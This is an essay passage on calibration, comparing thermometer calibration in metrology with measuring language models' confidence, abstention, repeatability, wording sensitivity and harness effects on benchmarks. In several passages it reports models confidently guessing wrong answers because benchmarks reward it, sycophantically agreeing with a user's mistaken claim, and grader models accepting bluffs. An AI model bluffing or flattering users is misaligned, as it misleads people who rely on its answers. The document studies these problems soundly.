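Tal concludes, surprisingly, that measurement standards help keep large networks of procedures coherent but are not necessary for calibration. OIML's definition, by contrast, includes standards in the first step. Venner (2022), in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, complains that another of Tal's examples, which calibrates an instrument with blocks of known length, does not explain how anyone makes a block of known length. The complaint is fair for everyday work, where technicians need standards. But whoever made the first standards could not have calibrated them against earlier ones.

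Models of an instrument differ in how much they include. *The Process of Transforming an Advanced Lab Course* (2012), on teaching experimental physics, observes that measuring devices are often black boxes to their users. The simplest model of a device has an input quantity, an output quantity and a function that connects them. The technician's equation is one such model, and black-box calibration means fitting such a function to known inputs and observed outputs. In white-box calibration, people model the instrument's parts and use them to predict how the whole will behave. Venner reports that Tal describes a white-box model as a collection of modules.

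Suppose the thermometer contains a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises by about 0.4 ohms per degree. A cable connects the wire to a circuit that measures the resistance, and a chip converts the resistance into digits. An engineer who models each part can see that the cable's resistance adds to the wire's. If somebody fits a longer cable that adds 0.2 ohms, she can predict that every reading will be half a degree too high without putting the thermometer in a bath. The technician's equation has no term for the cable, so it would keep producing readings to one decimal place, all wrong by the same amount, until the next calibration.

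In white-box calibration, the engineer may leave something out of the model. If heat leaked along the metal stem, for instance, a correct model of the wire, cable and chip would still give the wrong temperature. Engineers therefore check white-box models against standards too. *Modelling of measuring systems* (2024) also recognizes grey-box models, which lie in between. An engineer might know the form of an equation from physics and fit its constants to data.

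Scoring a chatbot's answers against a key treats the chatbot as a black box. The score can be good evidence of how well the chatbot answers similar questions, but it gives little warning of errors that appear when the wording or subject changes in a way the tester didn't think to try. Similarly, calibrating an instrument with a short cable may not reveal the error that a longer cable introduces.

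### Before there was a thermometer

The technician assumed that water boils at 100 °C. Early thermometer makers could not look this up, and they had no thermometer to test whether water always boils at the same temperature.

In Isaac's account, people began with their sensations of hot and cold and noticed that fluids change volume roughly in step with them. They used this to build thermoscopes, devices that show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. An experimenter could put a thermoscope in boiling water on many days and see whether the fluid returned to the same mark. If it did, boiling water was steady enough to serve as a fixed point, at least as far as the thermoscope could show. The thermoscope also let people correct the sensations they had started from. A cave feels colder in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer. People trusted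 the thermoscope over their sensations because its results were more regular across places and observers.

Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. *The nature of a calibration problem* describes marking the height of a thermometer's liquid in ice and in boiling water, then dividing the distance into 100 equal parts. If two people do this with different fluids, their thermometers agree at 0 and 100 but may show 50 and 48 in the same warm bath (invented figures), because fluids don't all expand in the same way. To find out which fluid expands evenly, they would have to know the temperature already. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which one does until people choose a standard fluid by convention.

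In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault used a test, called comparability, that did not require knowing the true temperature. Two thermometers of a good type should agree at every point on the scale, even if their makers used different glass or a different amount of fluid. If they disagree in the same bath, at least one of them must be wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Tal (2013), citing the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, writes in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard in the mid-nineteenth century because of detailed experiments on how reproducible the different fluids' results were. The choice was therefore less arbitrary than Mach's view suggests.

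The test can rule out a bad type of thermometer but can't prove that a good one is right, because all air thermometers could agree perfectly and still depart from even expansion in the same way. Chang answers that scientists did not need a perfect starting point. They could proceed by what he calls epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before it and improves on it by the standards of certain aims, such as consistency or precision. Sensation was good enough to make thermoscopes plausible, and thermoscopes were good enough to find fixed points. Scientists could then use numerical thermometers to test theories of heat, and use those theories to work out better corrections for thermometers. This process is circular only if we insist that the first step take nothing for granted.

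Philosophers disagree about what the process achieves. Chang holds that scientists can say their measurements have improved but not that they have come closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac replies that when procedures based on different theories give the same precise number, the agreement must be partly due to the world. His argument seems right for temperature today, but it helps less when people first start measuring something and have only one kind of procedure.

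Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, raises a related worry about extending measurement beyond existing standards. A new pressure gauge may agree with an old one wherever both work, but go wrong at pressures too high for the old one. The gauges might even measure different quantities. Tal assumes that they measure the same one. Jalloh wants to test this by checking that the equations connecting the two gauges have the same physical dimensions on both sides. An equation between a mass and a length would fail this check. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, so the check can expose some mistakes but not all.

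People can therefore start measuring without a standard, as long as they have something that stays constant and a test that a bad instrument could fail. Thermometry had both. Someone who wants to calibrate a chatbot on questions with no known answers could borrow Regnault's test by putting the same questions to several models trained in the same way and rejecting that training method if the answers disagree. Agreement wouldn't show that the answers are right, because the models may have learned the same mistake from the same text. There is also no equivalent of boiling water, which anyone could produce again the next day to check whether a thermometer gave the same reading.

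Iteration may not suit every subject, either. Tal doubts that it could settle whether a questionnaire measures well-being, because what such a questionnaire ought to measure depends partly on ethical considerations. Asking a chatbot whether to leave a job is much more like trying to measure well-being than like measuring the temperature of a bath.

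## Confidence calibration in language models

Researchers check a language model's confidence calibration the way they would check a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove her wrong, but someone can collect all the days on which she gave 70% and count how many were wet. Her forecasts are well calibrated if it rained on about 70% of those days and her other percentages match the outcomes as closely. For a language model, researchers collect the answers it gave with 70% confidence and count how many are right.

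Calibrating a language model's confidence differs from calibrating a thermometer, but it could still be very useful. If a chatbot's answers came with a reliable probability of being right, users would have something like a margin of error.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model doesn't normally output a confidence with its answer, so researchers need a way to get one. Keeling and Street describe three methods, using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example.

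Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it whether a statement is true or false and reading the probability it gives to the token "True". This works best for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) applied the method to practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers to which the older GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

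Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates its answer by random sampling, as it does all its text, so the same question may produce "75%" one time and "85%" the next.

The remaining method is to ask the question many times and see how often the answers agree. If 95 replies out of 100 name Fincher, researchers take the model's confidence to be about 95%. They have to decide which replies count as the same, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, then treats the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Semantic entropy, a related measure, also groups replies by meaning.

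These methods can give three different confidence values for the same model and question. The sampling temperature also affects how often the answers agree. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training. A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without the method used to obtain the confidence.

### Expected calibration error

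To express calibration as one number, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|,

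where *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. In the 90% bin, 70 answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. In the 60% bin, 60 are right, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

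Suppose another model is right 70% of the time and states a confidence of 70% after every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model with the worse ECE is slightly more helpful here, since its answers at 90% are somewhat more likely to be right than its answers at 60%.

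Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, commonly with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The model that always states 70% gets 0.5, and the model with 200 answers gets about 0.55.

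### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy before and after post-training. The test used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The model's confidence generally matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards.

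GPT-4 is an old model, but Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They tested several families of models, with half a billion to 70 billion weights, on four sets of questions. The models answered in a single word, in a sentence, or after reasoning step by step. Only base models, which have only been pre-trained, were reliably well calibrated, and only when they answered without reasoning step by step.

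Pre-training produces calibration even though developers don't train for it. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer for a certain group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It would predict the training text better if it shifted some probability away from that answer on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training will probably produce an improvement that is easy to learn. To make this one, the model needs some internal estimate of what its answer will be before it produces the first word. That is plausible when the answer is a capital city, but not when it depends on a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one step of this argument and have partial support for the others.

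The argument is also limited for questions about the world, because pre-training teaches a model to match text and would make it confident of a mistake that most writers repeat.

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every model size and with all three methods of estimating uncertainty. Damani and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that, after training on human feedback, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The results may differ because the studies used different models, questions or ways of obtaining confidence. Neither GPT-4's result nor Qwen3's shows whether a newer chatbot is well calibrated.

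### Why models guess

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three separate tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to both stages of training.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often new ones would appear in more of the same text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this share also sets an approximate minimum for a base model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. They don't think errors are inevitable for every system, since a program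 that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would make none.

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer more often, but most benchmarks give developers a reason not to do this. A right answer typically earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it declines. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. A developer who chooses between two versions of a model by their scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

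Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's probability of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90% a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 60% sure would expect to lose three points by answering. Kalai and colleagues want to build this rule into the established benchmarks, because they expect developers to keep optimizing for those whatever a separate test of hallucination shows.

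Damani and colleagues strengthen this argument about incentives with some evidence that changing the reward changes the model. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The model had to answer questions from up to ten supplied paragraphs and then state its confidence. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

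The usual reward for such training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty, the square of the gap between the stated confidence *q* and the result:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Not every penalty that encourages accurate confidence has this property. With a logarithmic one, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

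| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

With the usual reward, the model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence after every answer would get exactly this result, and the AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with that explanation. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, however, the ECE was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

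The base model's ECE of 0.53 need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated, because they measured agreement among samples, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number. The AUROC of 0.69 is also a reason not to read too much into the ECE of 0.03. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would have the higher confidence nearly a third of the time (counting half of any ties).

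### Declining to answer

Many users would be content without a percentage if the chatbot declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions, including one about the energy content of coal coke, and covers 42 topics. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident.

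The main score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers it. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. In November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49 questions in every 100 and scored below zero. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but ranked first with a score of 4.8, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

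Newer models do much better, though Artificial Analysis has changed the questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. These figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers were right about 93% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1's about 76%. Someone who can't check the answers may therefore prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, despite its lower accuracy.

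A model can also decline too often. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Given how the rate is defined, it must have declined nearly every question that it didn't get at least partly right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Declining can also prevent wrong answers. Two small models in the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject of the question correctly in 38.8% of cases, but Llama declined more and so was wrong in 30% of cases, compared with 59% for Gemma.

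How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. AA-Omniscience deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A pharmacist checking a dose would want a much higher threshold, and a high score on this test doesn't show that the model could meet it.

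### Answer keys as standards

In all these tests the answer key serves as the standard, and the people who write it can be mistaken.

Suppose 5% of the answers in an answer key are wrong (the figures are invented). A model that is right on 99% of the questions and states 99% confidence each time is almost perfectly calibrated. If it never repeats one of the key's mistakes, only about 94% of its answers (0.99 × 0.95) will match the key, and the model will appear overconfident by five percentage points. A model that gave the same answers but stated 94% would seem perfectly calibrated. The distortion is half as large for answers given with 50% confidence, so errors in the key distort measured calibration most at high confidence, where users are most likely to act without checking.

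Some mistakes come from ambiguous questions. An automated system wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience from authoritative publications and then revised them, and people reviewed the results. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, which could have had many correct answers. The revised question asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system discarded another question, about a copper mine's output at a certain price, because it was too ambiguous to repair. The same definitional uncertainty made the population of Lagos hard to determine, and if an answer key doesn't allow for it, some reasonable answers will count as wrong.

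Grading is another source of error. Artificial Analysis used a Gemini model to compare answers with the key. For the question about coal coke, "24.8" counts as correct and "25" as partly correct. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried. That was a sensible check, but a metrologist would also want to know how often the grader is wrong and include that in the uncertainty of every score. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

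Benchmarks for programming and similar work often use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench, for example, counts a model's fix to a program as correct if it passes a set of tests, so a bad test can reject a good fix or accept a faulty one. The conditions of the test can also cause failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Artificial Analysis describes Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, as a revision that corrected instructions and environments so that scores would reflect what the models can do.

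### How the two kinds of calibration compare

Hospital laboratories, like benchmarks, rely on standards that somebody else prepared. A reference material's certificate is traceable, so hospital staff can see how much uncertainty each comparison added. A benchmark's answer key may cite a good publication, but the citation doesn't give the probability that the publication is wrong or that the question writer misread it. Without those probabilities, nobody can work out how much of a small expected calibration error (ECE) comes from the key.

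The technician's work also gave her a formula for correcting new readings. ECE is only a score, so it provides no such formula, and it doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low. Researchers can calculate a correction separately, for example by temperature scaling. They use questions with known answers to choose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the results, then apply it to new questions. If the model gives two options 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of two early language models on the kinds of data they had been trained on.

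Correcting a thermometer reading from 38.5 °C to 38.2 °C gives a nurse a more accurate idea of a patient's temperature, but correcting a chatbot's confidence doesn't change its answer. If a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, lowering its confidence from 90% to 75% gives the user more reason to check the answer, but no better idea of what the capital is.

The two operations are much more alike when the answer is itself a number. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed reference model supplied the correct probabilities for a set of scenarios. The researchers fitted a correction to GPT-4.1-mini's answers on 240 of them, then applied it to scenarios they had held back. The correction raised the average probability for an outcome labeled "Bull" from 0.18 to 0.35, against a correct average of 0.40.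 This is calibration in the technician's sense, with standards, a fitted function and new readings. The researchers could do it because they had a formula for the right answer, which people who consult a chatbot usually lack.

Confidence calibration describes a whole class of answers, which limits what a user can conclude from it about a single one. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, half naming capitals and half giving drug doses, and gets 48 capitals and 22 doses right (invented figures). The class is perfectly calibrated, since 70 answers are right, but a nurse who asks only about doses will find that fewer than half are. Her thermometer's calibration certificate also describes many readings, but she has reason to expect about the same error with her next patient, because people have found out what changes the error and kept those conditions steady. For a chatbot, somebody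 would have to test the doses separately.

A dose that a model gives with a well-calibrated confidence of 95% may still be wrong by any amount. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to correct a model's confidence after training, but warns that better calibration may increase people's trust in outputs that are still wrong.

### Whether a model has any confidence to measure

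So far "confidence" has meant a number obtained from a model in one of three ways. Many researchers take this number to measure the model's credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The best evidence comes from probes, small programs trained to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, so the model contains some information about truth, but this doesn't show that the model believes anything or that its beliefs come in degrees.

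Even if credences exist, the three methods might not measure them. With token probabilities, for example, researchers could take the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence, but the model might also have answered "Sure" or "Absolutely". They could add up the probabilities for all forms of yes and divide by the total for all forms of yes and no, but that leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one degree of belief. Rewording the question can also change all these probabilities.

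They are less pessimistic about agreement among samples, provided that researchers avoid settings that distort it, but they complain that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a credence. Nakkiran and colleagues have since offered an explanation of why agreement should match accuracy in base models. This helps a user decide which answers to check, since she needs only that match to do so. It doesn't settle whether the spread reveals credences, because the explanation concerns the model's probabilities for its own answers and would hold whether or not those probabilities amount to beliefs.

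Keeling and Street point out that some researchers who want to train honest models distinguish between a model that reports its own confidence and one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person. Both models could state 70% confidence in the same answers and have the same expected calibration error, so these researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

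## Stability across repetition, wording and version

Anyone can check whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice, without the answer key that researchers need to test a model's confidence. Metrologists treat stability as separate from correctness, since a thermometer stuck at 37.0 is perfectly stable whatever the actual temperature. But if two readings of the same temperature differ by a degree, at least one is wrong by half a degree or more, and if a chatbot names two different capitals for one country, at least one answer is usually wrong.

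### Four terms from the laboratory

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same person repeats a measurement with the same instrument, procedure and conditions within a short time. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature three times in five minutes might get 38.4, 38.5 and 38.5 °C. The equivalent for a language model is to send the same prompt to the same version several times, in fresh conversations with the same settings.

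Reproducibility is agreement when some of those conditions change, for example when another nurse uses another thermometer. For a language model, another researcher might run the same weights on different computers.

Metrologists distinguish influence quantities, which affect a reading without changing the quantity being measured, from changes in that quantity itself. Warmth makes a steel rod longer, so a caliper should then give a larger figure. If the caliper's jaws aren't parallel, the figure is wrong even though the rod hasn't changed. The same distinction applies to prompts. Someone who changes "Lagos" to "Lagos State" is asking for a different number, so the answer should change, but it should stay the same if she only adds a blank line.

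Drift is a change in an instrument's readings over time caused by a change in the instrument itself, such as the aging of a sensor. A language model's weights don't age, so drift in a chatbot comes from its developer changing the model or its hidden instructions.

### Asking the same question again

The hypothetical model that names Canberra with 80% probability gives varying answers because the system draws its tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this, because the system then always picks the most probable token.

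For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Alibaba model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

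The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Running a language model involves a huge number of additions for every token, and their order depends on the amount of work.

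A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. This can change the last digits of the model's scores for the possible tokens, though nothing from the other prompts leaks into the reply. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would always get the same replies. But the load on the server is an influence quantity that a single user can't observe or control, so the variation looks random to her.

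A change in the last digits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model make 32,640 predictions twice, once with each text alone and once with texts in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of predictions with the closest scores. No top token changed when they repeated the unbatched run, so the batching was responsible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly reports that numerical variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

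Small chances of a change add up over a long reply. If every token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.9981³⁰⁰) of containing at least one change. A one-word answer that the model strongly favors should be much more repeatable than an essay.

Many of these changes are harmless. Queens is part of New York City, so the two replies about Feynman's birthplace support the same conclusion. The risk is greater when a model reasons at length before answering, because an early change can alter the rest of the reasoning. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how reproducible four small models were at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the combinations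 of 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them, and on a larger set of mathematics problems the 16-bit standard deviation was about 1 point.

Engineers can remove this kind of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new software and 55 with an earlier version of it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that sampling at higher temperatures is repeatable only if the operator also fixes the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

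A system can also look stable only because of the conditions someone happened to test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of one model's predictions when the texts were 256 tokens long, but in none of them at 512 tokens. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that batching didn't affect the model.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making language models deterministic. One good reason for caution is that a fixed answer hides how close the alternatives were. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 45% and Canberra 40%, it will name Sydney every time at temperature zero. A user who samples 100 replies at a temperature of 1 will see the split, and researchers estimate confidence from how often such replies agree. Determinism helps with reproducing a result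 or finding a fault, but it is not evidence that the result is right.

### Repeated tasks

Repeatability is harder to achieve when a model has to take many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, which are systems that use tools such as databases and web browsers to complete tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so sampling may have caused some of the variation between attempts.

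They score the consistency of a task's outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The measure is strict, since four successes in five attempts score only (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

Outcome consistency was low across the models, including recent ones, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.829 for GPT-5.5 on 26 airline customer-service tasks. With five attempts per task, that corresponds to mixed results on roughly five to seven tasks. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined score, which also covers the agent's steps and use of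 resources, of 0.84 on this test but only 0.61 on a more open-ended one. An airline that tried each task once would not know which successes would repeat.

### Asking in other words

Early studies found that the wording of prompts had a large effect on models' performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) recounts that Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. It also cites work in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 points, and the model was slightly more sensitive than a version a tenth of its size. These figures compare the best and worst prompts, and that gap grows as researchers try more prompts, so a typical user would see a smaller effect.

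Average effects in more recent tests are smaller but still noticeable. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Wording may not be the only cause, since the models could have seen the original questions in training, or some paraphrases could have lost part of the meaning.

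To test newer and larger models, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. The latest models generally did modestly better than earlier ones. Many models remained sensitive to rewording, but most agents, surprisingly, coped well when the researchers made their tools fail. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000, while Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.894 for the earlier GPT-5.2.

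So sensitivity to wording has probably fallen in the best models, but this evidence is thin. GPT-5.2's shortfall is about two tasks in 26. The ratio also measures only average accuracy, so it stays at 1 even if rewording turns two successes into failures and two failures into successes.

In four smaller open models, Sadrieh found that an average of 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example, meaning that a wording which helped with one question hurt with another. This makes correction difficult. If a hot room made a balance read 2 grams too high for every object, its user could subtract 2 grams, but if the heat added 2 grams for some objects and took off 3 for others, knowing the room temperature wouldn't be enough to correct a reading.

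Some influences are regular enough to correct. In multiple-choice questions, a model may favor a particular letter regardless of the answer beside it. Sadrieh describes a method that shuffles the options for a few questions, estimates the preference for each letter and removes it. Another method replaces the question with "N/A", measures which answers the model still favors, and adjusts the model's probabilities until it favors none, as a shopkeeper zeroes a balance with the pan empty. Researchers can also ask in several wordings and combine the answers, though this means running the model more often. Sadrieh tried to make the model less sensitive to wording by changing how training combines different wordings of the same example. When he retrained all of a model's weights this way, the variation on individual examples fell by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy.

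The user's opinion can also be an influence quantity. A thermometer doesn't read higher because the nurse expects a fever, but a chatbot receives her expectation as part of the prompt. Suppose she writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" The capital is Canberra whatever she thinks, so if her remark makes the model more likely to agree with her, it has introduced an error. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It is particularly misleading because she will take the agreement as confirmation, but a model that agrees with everyone provides no evidence. To check for it, she could ask again in a fresh conversation without giving an opinion, and once more in another, giving the opposite opinion. A symptom she reports should affect the answer, however, because it is evidence about the patient.

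### Two scores for one model

The wording of a prompt is only part of a model's setup. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model on a test of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The score reflects how efficiently the player solves the games. The difference between the two sets was the harness, the program that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

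| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best in each column and come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the gap is 36 points. Changing the effort setting moves the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the other, so the effect of one influence quantity, effort, depends on another, the harness.

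With the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that turning on these two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. It said that the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn.

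ARC Prize regards the harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. It has a commercial interest in the higher scores, but its recommendation makes sense for people who use those products.

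For anyone relying on an answer, the instrument is the model together with its settings and harness, because all of them help produce the indication. An engineer can calibrate a thermometer's platinum wire separately from its cable and meter because she has equations for combining them, but nobody has such equations for a model and a harness. If an airline builds a customer-service agent on GPT-6 Astra with its own instructions and tools, neither column of the table applies to that agent, so the airline has to test the combination.

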